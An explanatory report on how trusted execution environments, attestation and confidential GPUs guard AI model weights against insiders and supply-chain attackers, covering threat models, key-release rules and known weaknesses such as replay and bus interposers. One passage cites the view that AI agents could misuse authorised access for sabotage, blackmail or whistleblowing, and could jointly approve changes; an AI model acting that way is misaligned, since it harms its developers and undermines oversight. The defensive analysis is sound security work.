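# Does hardware-rooted security protect AI models against insiders and supply-chain attacks? The evidence

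## What is hardware-rooted security, and how is it meant to guard a model?

Hardware-rooted security is a family of computer protections that depend on a chip containing a secret key and a small program that its maker fixed in silicon. With these, a machine can check its own software as it starts, hide data from the people who run it, and give a remote party signed evidence of what it has loaded. AI developers and policy researchers propose using such protections to guard AI models against insiders and supply-chain attackers, whom passwords and firewalls are poor at stopping. An insider has legitimate access to the building, machines, code or keys, and misuses it. A supply-chain attacker corrupts a component, such as a memory module or a software library, before it reaches its users.

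### The weights, and why ordinary encryption falls short

Hardware-rooted security is meant to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single solid-state drive. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The weights are also the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing, which is why RAND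 calls them the crown jewels. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, says the biggest risk for a company that places its model on other people's machines is theft by the owners of those machines.

Model weights need protection from tampering (a loss of integrity) as well as theft (a loss of secrecy). Someone who can write to the weights can change what the model does, for example by retraining it to drop its refusals or to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Users then go on trusting a model that differs from the one its developer tested. Tampering does not require moving two terabytes of data out of the building, so a defence that monitors large outgoing transfers will not stop it.

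Security engineers distinguish between data at rest on a disk, data in transit across a network, and data in use, which sits in a processor's memory while a program works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit well, but it fails for data in use because a model needs full access to its weights to multiply the user's input through them and produce an answer. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would remove the problem, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge it too immature for models of this size. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore stay readable in memory while the model runs, and an administrator can copy them. Chip makers built trusted execution environments, described below, to protect data in use.

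### The root of trust and the boot

Software cannot verify that a machine is uncompromised if an attacker controls a layer beneath it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of LoJax, malware discovered in August 2018. LoJax infected the firmware that starts a computer, so it survived reinstalling the operating system, and standard virus scans could not detect it.

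The root of trust is the component against which the machine checks everything else, and which is not itself checked. It is usually a key and a small program fixed in a chip. The key often sits in fuses, which are one-time programmable bits set at the factory. NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, one of its AI processors. Another way to hold a chip's secret is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation. Bartock and colleagues advise keeping the root as small as possible, because the maker cannot patch a program that no attacker can change.

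Trust passes from the root one stage at a time. The fixed program checks the firmware, the firmware checks the bootloader, and the bootloader checks the operating system, each before handing over control. Each check produces a cryptographic hash of the software, called a measurement. This short number changes if anyone alters even one bit of the code.

Secure boot and measured boot differ in what happens next. Under secure boot, the machine checks the digital signature on the next program and refuses to run it if the check fails. Measured boot, as *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains, involves no such check. The machine records the hash and runs the program regardless. Many servers keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register by the rule

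r_new = H(r_old ‖ h)

where H is the hash function, h is the hash of the next component and ‖ joins the two strings. Malicious code that runs late in the boot can add entries, but it has no feasible way to bring the register back to the value that a clean start would have left. On request the TPM signs the register values with a private key that never leaves the hardware, as MITRE's *TPM Boot Integrity* describes, and a verifier compares them with the values it expects.

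Secure boot therefore blocks unapproved software as the machine starts, and whoever holds the signing key decides what is approved. An old version with known holes still has a valid signature, so secure boot accepts it unless the machine also keeps a list of revoked versions. Measured boot does not block software by itself, but it lets someone elsewhere decide whether to trust the machine with a secret, using their own list of approved measurements. A developer whose weights are stored in another company's data centre needs this remote check more than secure boot.

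### The trusted execution environment

A clean boot does not protect a program from the machine's administrator. Cloud operators run their customers' programs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical server. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs them, can normally read everything inside them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a hierarchy in which each lower level can observe and control the levels above it.

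A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data shielded from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three properties of a TEE. Not even the operating system's kernel can access its memory. Debugging tools, which would let an outsider pause the program and inspect it, do not work on it. It can also produce a signed proof of the code it is running. Security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data.

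Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written programs, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. Newer server processors can run an entire virtual machine as a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Existing programs can move into one with few changes, which makes the design practical for AI. But the design also enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. The base no longer includes the hypervisor or the host's operating system, but it now includes the guest's operating system and all its services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

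Much of the shielding comes from memory encryption. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back, using a separate key for each confidential virtual machine. The keys stay inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the contents of the memory modules gets ciphertext. But the processor computes on unencrypted data inside the chip. Large models do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips, so the shielding has to extend to the GPU and its link to the processor.

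### Attestation and key release

A TEE is useful to a model's owner only if the owner can tell it from an imitation. A dishonest cloud operator could present an ordinary virtual machine as confidential and receive the weights. Attestation addresses this by having a remote party check a report of measurements, signed by a key in the chip, before trusting the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists protecting a machine-learning model among attestation's typical uses. A service checks the report and then sends the device either the model or a key to decrypt a copy it already has.

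Sending only the key is called key release. It suits a large model because two terabytes of ciphertext can sit in ordinary cloud storage while the 32-byte key is sent securely. The ciphertext still needs some protection because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, a thief can copy it now and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the cipher.

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a cloud provider's server. The steps below combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

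1. The developer builds the virtual-machine image that will load the model, computes the measurement it should produce and puts that value on an approved list. The developer also encrypts the weights under a key K, stores the ciphertext in the cloud and gives K to a key server.
2. The cloud provider boots the image as a confidential virtual machine. The processor hashes the image as it loads, which yields the measurement m.
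3. The key server sends a challenge n, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The loading program creates a temporary pair of keys inside the TEE, one public and one private. The chip signs m, n and the temporary public key together.
5. The key server checks the signed report. If the report passes, the server encrypts K with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loading program recovers K with the temporary private key, decrypts the weights inside protected memory and begins to answer requests.

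All of these messages pass through the cloud provider's own software, since the TEE has no other route to the outside. That software can block the messages, but it cannot read K because the temporary private key exists only inside the TEE. It also cannot substitute its own public key, because the chip's signature covers the genuine one.

Tampering with the stored weights also fails if the developer used an authenticated cipher such as AES-GCM, which rejects altered ciphertext. But anyone who holds the key K can encrypt altered weights that pass the check, so a developer worried about its own staff also needs to sign the weights with a different key.

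The check in step 5 amounts to a rule. Release K only if:

1. the signature on the report is valid, and its chain of certificates leads back to the chip maker;
2. the challenge in the report equals n;
3. the measurement m is on the approved list.

Without the certificate chain, anyone with a laptop could forge a report. Without the challenge, an attacker could reuse a report that a machine signed last month, before its secrets leaked. Without the approved list, a genuine chip would obtain the key K for any program, including one that writes the weights to a disk.

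The chip maker controls the signature because it certifies the key in each chip, guards the root certificate and decides which chips to revoke. NVIDIA runs an online service where customers can check whether a GPU's certificate is still valid. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers who compromise the process that installs these keys, in the factory or elsewhere, can forge the evidence.

Whoever runs the key server controls the challenge, and has to generate unpredictable numbers and compare them honestly. A match shows that the chip signed the report after the server sent n, but the measurements in the report may date from much earlier, such as the moment of boot. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine an hour after it starts, a measurement taken at launch will not change.

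The model's owner is supposed to control the approved list, but in practice anyone who can edit it does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon's cloud service. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key server's policy to admit a new user and decrypts the weights without attacking a TEE. An outdated list also puts the weights at risk. If the owner discovers a flaw in an old image but forgets to remove that image from the list, an attacker can boot it on a genuine chip, answer a new challenge correctly, receive K and then exploit the flaw.

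By design, the cloud provider controls none of the three conditions, but a developer can easily undo this. The most convenient place to keep K is the provider's own key-management service, where, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede, the provider can reach the key both physically and over the network. Renting the server and the key service from the same company therefore gives that company control of the challenge and the list. Even with a separate key server, the provider can still switch the machine off, so under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, availability still depends on the provider.

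### How to judge a protection

The value of each of these protections depends on which attacker it stops, how hard it is for that attacker to get past it, and whose honesty it relies on. Disk encryption, for example, prevents someone who steals a drive from reading its data as long as the cipher remains unbroken, and it relies on the honesty of whoever keeps the key. It does not protect the data from the administrator of a running server.

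The makers and critics of TEEs disagree about which attackers they should stop. In one document, NVIDIA includes a host administrator who tries to read a guest's memory, but excludes physical attacks, a compromised key-release administrator and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power, memory traffic or another by-product of computing. Yet when NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on the H100, it listed physical attacks among the threats in scope. Allen and colleagues hold that TEEs defend against software attackers, and that the versions in today's servers gave up resistance to physical attack in return for speed. Schneier holds that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs should withstand. A developer whose weights are stored in someone else's building has to settle this question, because a technician with a key to the server room is both an insider and a physical attacker.

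## Which insiders and suppliers could it stop in principle?

If every chip worked as its maker intends, hardware-rooted security would stop the people who run a server from reading the weights on it. It would do little about people the developer has authorised to use the weights. It would also fail against anyone who can change which software the developer approves, unless a second person has to agree to the change. In the supply chain, it would expose a counterfeit processor but not a dishonest employee of the company that makes the genuine ones.

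A developer who runs a model on rented servers has to consider eight kinds of attacker:

- a cloud administrator with remote control of the host
- a technician who can touch the server
- a researcher authorised to use the weights
- an engineer who can change the approved software
- whoever holds the signing keys or the release key
- an AI agent running with a staff member's credentials
- an employee of the chip maker
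- a party that handles the hardware in transit

One person can hold several of these positions. The same key-release rule applies to all eight. The key server releases K, the key to the weights, only if the chip signature is valid, the challenge matches and the measurement is approved. These checks cover machines and software, but not the intentions of the people using them.

### RAND's scale of attackers

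Much of the vocabulary for these threats comes from RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by their people, time and money, and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

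| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources per operation | Measures that bear on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Minimal permissions and an access log; the organisation trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own systems |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Logs of all sensitive interactions, but insiders are outside the threat model |
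| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Two-person approval, restricted interfaces to the weights, background checks |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | No one person or pair can reach the server without further approval; confidential computing |
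| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody works on the system alone; no way to recover a lost key |

RAND first includes insiders in its scale at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, but the defensive measures overlap only in part.

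Outsiders can also recruit insiders easily. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of gaining an employee's cooperation, by bribery or persuasion, at 4 out of 5 for OC3 and OC4 attackers, meaning a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success against an average technology company with only basic security. For OC5 attackers the score was 5, meaning a chance of more than 80 per cent. Recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want, so an employee may help a foreign state without knowing it.

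*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, keeps the earlier definitions of attackers and levels. It renames the original levels, SL1 to SL5, as WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and adds five insight security levels for the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. The new measures extend those for weights. Hardware can do much less to protect an insight than a two-terabyte file, because an employee can pass on the insight in a short conversation. Other researchers have begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard.

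### The people who run the machines

A cloud administrator controls the hypervisor and the host's operating system, and often the firmware. In its white paper on TDX, Intel calls such a person a system software adversary and assumes they can read and write the system's memory, tamper with the tables that map memory addresses, and send false interrupts to the guest.

The administrator has a genuine chip, so they can obtain a valid signature and answer a new challenge. But if they boot an altered image, its measurement no longer matches the approved list, and the key server does not release K. If they boot the approved image, the key server releases K encrypted so that only the TEE can decrypt it. Reading the memory afterwards also fails. On TDX, the processor raises a fault if outside software tries to use the guest's memory key. If that software tries to read the guest's memory with a different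 key, it gets a fixed pattern and not even the ciphertext.

A TEE can therefore stop this attacker in principle. Google (2023), which rents out such machines, said TDX assures customers that Google itself cannot read their virtual machines, even with full control of the host.

The assurance depends on what the key server checks. The host creates the virtual machine and could start the approved image with debugging switched on, which opens the machine to inspection. Intel includes the debug setting in the signed report but not in the measurement, so a key server that compares only measurements would not detect the change.

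An administrator who cannot read the guest's memory can still watch how the guest uses it. Rust Digger, a catalogue of software packages, reproduces part of AMD's threat-model table for SEV-SNP. The table shows no protection against an attacker who tracks how the guest uses the processor's cache, follows its access to memory pages or identifies its work from performance counters. Google's review of TDX 1.5 excluded leaks of memory access patterns, although Google knew of the risk.

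The guest's own programs are another weak point. Intel excludes them from its threat model for Linux guests, and warns that a debugging tool that trusts data from the host could allow many more attacks.

A technician with physical access to the server could cheat the key server only by extracting the chip's private signing key. With that key, the technician could forge a report containing any challenge and any measurement, which would satisfy the whole rule. It may be easier to wait until the key server has properly released K, then attack the memory that holds the weights. Intel's white paper describes a hardware adversary who taps the connection between the processor and its memory modules.

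Memory encryption defeats a cold-boot attack, in which someone chills the memory modules so that they hold their contents, then reads them on another machine. TDX can also attach a 28-bit check value to each small block of memory. A random forgery has about a 1 in 268 million (2²⁸) chance of passing, and a single failed check shuts down the virtual machine.

But if the technician records a block together with its check value and puts both back later, the check still passes. This replay attack breaks freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written. Intel says TDX does not defend against physical replay. TDX also has a weaker mode without check values, which stops only tampering by software. The chip's certificate shows which mode is on, so the owner of the weights can refuse machines that use the weaker one.

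AMD's SEV-SNP treats the host similarly to TDX. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes it as treating the hypervisor as fully untrusted and adding integrity protection to memory. Its physical protection covers "offline" attacks such as cold boot, according to slides by AMD's Brijesh Singh. AMD excludes attacks on a running server's hardware, which it confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a notice about a device placed on the memory bus. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also excludes a method for making two addresses refer to the same piece of memory. AMD planned no fix for either attack.

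The table compares the three makers' stated aims. The NVIDIA row draws on the documents discussed earlier.

| Technology | What the maker sets out to stop | What the maker leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Administrators, hypervisor and firmware that read, alter or replay guest memory through software; cold-boot attacks; some reading and tampering on the memory bus | Replay of memory by physical means; denial of service by the host |
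| AMD SEV-SNP | A hypervisor that reads, alters or replays guest data; offline physical attacks such as cold boot | Devices on the memory bus; memory aliasing by someone with access to the motherboard; leaks through cache use, page access and performance counters |
| NVIDIA GPU confidential computing | A host administrator who tries to read a guest's memory | Physical attacks (though NVIDIA listed them as in scope when it launched the feature on the H100); side channels; a compromised key-release administrator; availability |

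These are design goals. AMD (2020) tells readers to treat every description in its SEV-SNP white paper as a goal, not a guarantee. Other people's descriptions of a technology can also be broader than the manufacturer's. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting guests from "the host and physical attacks", but omits Intel's exception for replay.

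### The people who work for the developer

An authorised researcher already satisfies the key-release rule, because the chip is genuine, the challenge is new and the developer approved the software for researchers to use. What the researcher can steal depends on what that software lets them do. RAND points out that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give full access to the weights. If such a tool is on the approved list, the researcher can copy the weights even though the TEE hides them from the cloud provider.

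The remedy is a narrower interface. RAND offers three:

- **Approved functions only.** Users can send text to the model and receive text, or run specific training steps, but cannot read the weights. Even a function that returns one chosen weight is unsafe, because a user can call it repeatedly until they have them all.
- **Any code, but limited output.** Researchers run what they like in a secure environment that lets out only a small amount of data.
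- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on machines without network connections, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

RAND suggests limiting each researcher's output to one gigabyte a month and, as an example, capping the number of accounts at 50. It also warns that a thief may need only four bits per weight for a usable copy, which would shrink a trillion-parameter model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to take out that much data, but 50 researchers working together would need ten months. The limit therefore works well against a lone insider and much less well against a group, or against one intruder who has taken over many accounts. A thief who needs only part of the model would finish sooner.

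RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. A more basic problem is that a key server does not control the use of copies kept outside the protected system. Developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

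An engineer who can change the approved software has a more direct route to the weights. Suppose the engineer adds a line to the loading program that copies the decrypted weights to an outside address. The new image has a new measurement, m′, which the key server would refuse. But if the engineer can also add m′ to the approved list, a genuine chip will sign it, the challenge will match, and the key server will release K, because the chip cannot distinguish an honest entry on the list from a dishonest one. Memory encryption will then hide the altered program from the cloud administrator, who might otherwise have noticed it.

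As a defence, RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the requirement. SL4 adds a delay between proposal and approval, for example 24 hours, so that a thief who takes over several employees' computers overnight cannot propose and approve a change before anyone sees it.

The second approval has to cover every step that determines the measurement. If two people review the source code but one person controls the machine that builds the image, that person can build something else. If one person can edit the list alone, the code review protects nothing. And if a single administrator can switch off the two-person requirement, the developer is again trusting one insider. If the requirement holds at every step, the thief has to recruit or deceive a second employee.

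People who control keys can get around the rule in different ways. Someone with a copy of K needs only the encrypted weights, not a chip, challenge or approved software. An administrator of the key server can release K without making the checks. If the key server approves any image with the developer's signature instead of listing each measurement, whoever holds the signing key decides which images are approved.

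A developer can reduce the power of a single keyholder by splitting K. One method is to choose a random string K₁ of the same length as K, and compute

K₂ = K ⊕ K₁

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Neither K₁ nor K₂ alone reveals anything about K. Two key servers, run by different people with separate approved lists, can each hold one share and make their own check. The loading program inside the TEE then recovers K by computing K₁ ⊕ K₂. This arrangement also stops an engineer who can edit only one of the lists. It does not stop someone who kept a copy of K from before the split.

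AI agents are a new kind of insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations which deploy AI models in high-stakes settings, such as government agencies, should treat them as insider risks. They warn that a model could use its authorised access for sabotage, blackmail or whistleblowing. The key-release rule restricts an agent with staff credentials exactly as it restricts the staff member. An agent with a researcher's account can use software that has already passed the checks, and one with an engineer's account may be able to change that software or the approved list.

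The two-person requirement needs more care when engineers delegate their approvals to AI agents. If both engineers use copies of the same model, one flaw in that model, or one malicious instruction that both copies read, could produce both approvals. At least one approval should therefore come from a human who has examined the change. Output limits are less affected by the use of agents, because they restrict the number of bytes that leave whether a person or an agent sends them.

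An AI agent can cause a leak without having harmful aims. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code could show restricted material to employees who are not cleared to see it.

### The suppliers

Intel's *Threat Modeling* lists nine kinds of adversary that the company considers when designing products. One is the "authorized adversary", who has authority from Intel or a partner and may have access to design or manufacturing systems. Yet the TDX white paper names only two primary adversaries, one who controls the host's software and one who attacks the hardware interfaces. An insider at Intel falls outside that model because, according to an earlier edition of the paper, the guest has to trust Intel's processor, the TDX module and the program that signs attestation reports.

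An employee of the chip maker who can copy a chip's private key, or issue a certificate for a false one, could forge a report that meets the signature condition. The report would contain the key server's new challenge, a measurement from the approved list and the employee's own public key. The key server would accept it and send back K, although no TEE was involved. The employee would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a network path to the key server, both of which the developer can guard by other means.

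Developers could detect some attacks by insiders at the chip maker. If an Intel employee signed a malicious version of the TDX module, the processor would record that module's measurement as it loaded. A developer who compares the measurement with a known good value could notice the change, but one who checks only for Intel's signature would not.

A party that handles hardware in transit has less control, and its success depends on what it changes. A counterfeit processor fails the signature check because it has no certified key. Altered firmware produces a different measurement if the chip measures that piece of firmware, but the key server must check the result to detect the change. A circuit hidden between the processor and a memory module may not appear in any measurement. In that case, the server would pass all three checks without any forged results, and the attacker would have a technician's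 access without entering the data centre.

RAND asks for stricter sourcing as the security level rises. At SL3, the organisation buys from reputable suppliers. At SL4, it also audits the code in all its hardware, and RAND identifies network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap here. At SL5, it accepts hardware only from its own staff or an extremely reliable source.

Software suppliers can attack more easily than people who handle the hardware. If the developer builds a malicious library into the approved image, the library becomes part of the approved measurement, so the image satisfies the rule on a genuine chip. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about insight theft rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They considered hardware tampering much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who usually lack physical access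 or contacts in manufacturing. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much outside code.

### What RAND asks of confidential computing

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. It appears in the SL4 benchmark with the words "when available", and with three conditions:

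1. The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
2. A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only audited, signed code specified in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response.

The makers' threat models do not meet the requirement for physical protection. RAND noted that GPU implementations lacked such protection in 2024, and the exclusions in the table above affect the processors too. A developer who relies on these products therefore needs guards and locks to provide the missing protection, and RAND asks for both at SL4.

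Requiring the key to stay inside the TEE conflicts with ordinary key release. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer creates the key and a key server holds it, so the developer's own keyholders can decrypt the weights. A key that never left its TEE would remove that ability, but it could not decrypt the same ciphertext on a second server. A company running a model on thousands of machines would therefore need a safe way to pass weights or keys between TEEs.

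The restriction on code could stop the researcher and the engineer, as long as the people who audit and sign the code are honest. To depend less on those people at SL5, RAND recommends developing a variant of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. The variant would hold the weights, and its hardware would allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. Even an engineer who changed the approved software could not make the device output the weights.

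RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND's specification requires an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which appears to be a mistake because the standard has only four levels. Even a perfect device would leave the ordinary interface open, and RAND accepts that an authorised user could still misuse the model through it.

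## How does a confidential GPU protect weights while they are in use?

A confidential GPU protects a model's weights by encrypting them on the way to the GPU's memory and restricting access to them once they arrive. NVIDIA released the first commercial version with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, and kept the feature in the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. To provide this protection, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU), and the weights pass through that machine first.

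NVIDIA describes the design only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, open-source driver code and their own experiments at IBM Research and Ohio State University.

### The route to the GPU

The weights start as ciphertext in cloud storage and end as plaintext in the GPU. The key and the method of protection change at each stage.

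| Place | Encrypted? | Whose key | What keeps others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Yes | K, which the developer created | The key server's three checks |
| Memory of the confidential virtual machine | Yes in the memory modules, but software inside the machine sees plaintext | A key that the CPU generates for that virtual machine | The CPU's memory encryption and access checks |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Yes | A session key agreed between the GPU and its driver | Encryption by the driver, decryption by the GPU |
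| GPU memory | No | None | Access rules in the GPU, and its packaging |

The loading program uses K to decrypt the weights inside the virtual machine. The GPU cannot read them there because the CPU blocks outside devices from the virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, therefore encrypts the weights again under a session key. It puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the ciphertext across PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, then checks and decrypts it.

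The cipher on this link is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper. For the i-th message mᵢ on a channel, the sender computes

(cᵢ, tᵢ) = Encrypt(k, IVᵢ, mᵢ)

where k is the session key, cᵢ is the ciphertext, tᵢ is a tag that reveals tampering, and IVᵢ is a number that both ends increase after every message. The receiver relies on its own count. If an attacker records message 5 and sends it again in place of message 9, the receiver decrypts it with IV₉, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. The PCIe link therefore has freshness, which TDX does not give the CPU's own memory against a physical attacker.

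Large models need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed. Blackwell can encrypt it, and NVIDIA says a Rubin rack extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The software has sometimes lagged behind the chips. The 2025 white paper describes a confidential virtual machine with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list only one GPU, so a developer has to check the driver release as well as the chip.

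### Three security processors and 44 keys

Three small processors inside the GPU set up and run the confidential mode:

- **The Foundation Security Processor (FSP)** starts first. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the next processor's firmware before letting it run.
- **The GPU System Processor (GSP)** manages the GPU and agrees a master secret with the driver.
- **The Secure Processor (SEC2)** sets up the protected memory, signs the attestation report, checks commands and erases memory after use.

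NVIDIA has described some of these roles inconsistently. In a company talk, it assigned attestation and the switch into confidential mode to the FSP, but in its patents it assigns both to SEC2. Gu and colleagues favour SEC2, and point out that the answer does not affect security because the user has to trust both processors.

SEC2 marks most of the GPU's memory as the compute protected region, which holds the weights. The host cannot read this region. Once a GPU computing unit has used the region, the hardware stops that unit from reaching any memory outside it. Bulk data leaves through a copy engine, a circuit that encrypts whatever it takes out of the region. The GSP encrypts the smaller amounts of data it sends to the driver.

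The encryption keys come from a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. In its simplest form, the driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, the GPU picks b and sends gᵇ, and both compute gᵃᵇ. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes it infeasible to recover a or b from the messages. The GPU and driver derive 44 session keys from this master secret. The GSP and SEC2 use six each, and the H100's eight copy engines use the other 32, since each engine has a separate key for each direction at each of two software privilege levels. Resetting the GPU destroys the keys.

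This kind of exchange does not prove the other party's identity, so the host could pose as a GPU. The device identity key, the private key in each chip's fuses, prevents this. Only SEC2 can use it. When the GPU boots, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU certifies the attestation key with the identity key, then uses the attestation key to sign the report.

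The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting. Software inside the confidential virtual machine checks the report in three stages:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one.
2. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
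3. It downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements and compares them with the report.

If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work. The developer computes the expected measurement of its own virtual machine, but it has to trust NVIDIA for the GPU's expected values.

### Plaintext in GPU memory

The weights sit in plaintext in the GPU's memory, which consists of stacks of chips in the same package as the processor. Only the computing units need plaintext, although Gu and colleagues say the weights must also be in plaintext in memory for the GPU to work on them. A CPU's TEE keeps its memory modules encrypted, and a GPU could in principle do the same. But the encryption would have to keep up with much faster memory, which transfers about 8 terabytes a second on Blackwell and 22 on Rubin, according to VentureBeat.

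Without encryption, the weights depend on the access rules for protection. Gu and colleagues tested one part of these rules, the firewall between the host and the GPU's control registers, which are small storage locations that govern how the chip behaves. Their program tried to read every location in a 16-megabyte window on an H100, about 4.2 million reads. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94 per cent in ordinary mode to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. Some of these locations have to stay open so that the host can manage the GPU, but NVIDIA does not document what they do, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them are harmless.

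The GPU's packaging protects its memory from a technician, who would have to open the package and probe tiny connections to tap it, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes such "sophisticated physical attacks" from its threat model. A technician would probably find it easier to attack the CPU, because its memory modules plug into sockets where someone can fit an interposer.

NVIDIA's documents on the newer chips do not show that this has changed. The white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes how data is encrypted on every path in and out of the GPU and decrypted on arrival. It refers once to keys for "GPU memories" but does not describe encrypting data stored there. NVIDIA's page on Rubin says the system protects GPU memory but doesn't explain how. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that weights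 stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what Blackwell encrypts includes only copies over PCIe, commands and NVLink traffic. Until NVIDIA documents memory encryption, a developer should assume that weights are in plaintext inside GPUs of all three generations.

### What the host can still see

Gu and colleagues also tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but they could assign only one H100 to a confidential virtual machine. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers. For the closed-source parts, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software calls, with a modified copy. They also inspected the shared memory from the host, as a dishonest administrator could. They identified six data paths.

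| Data path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Instructions for managing the GPU | Contents encrypted, but headers and queue pointers readable. The host could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small reads and writes to protected memory | Contents encrypted, but the time taken hints at the size |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory access | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new fault arrives. Low risk |
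| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Main traffic protected. The channel that sets it up has exposed queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands signed but readable. The host could forge the signal that erasure has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

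The researchers did not obtain any weights through these findings. Information about the traffic leaked, and a host could use it to infer some of what the GPU was doing. For example, the number of pieces in a command-queue message was often enough to identify the type of command.

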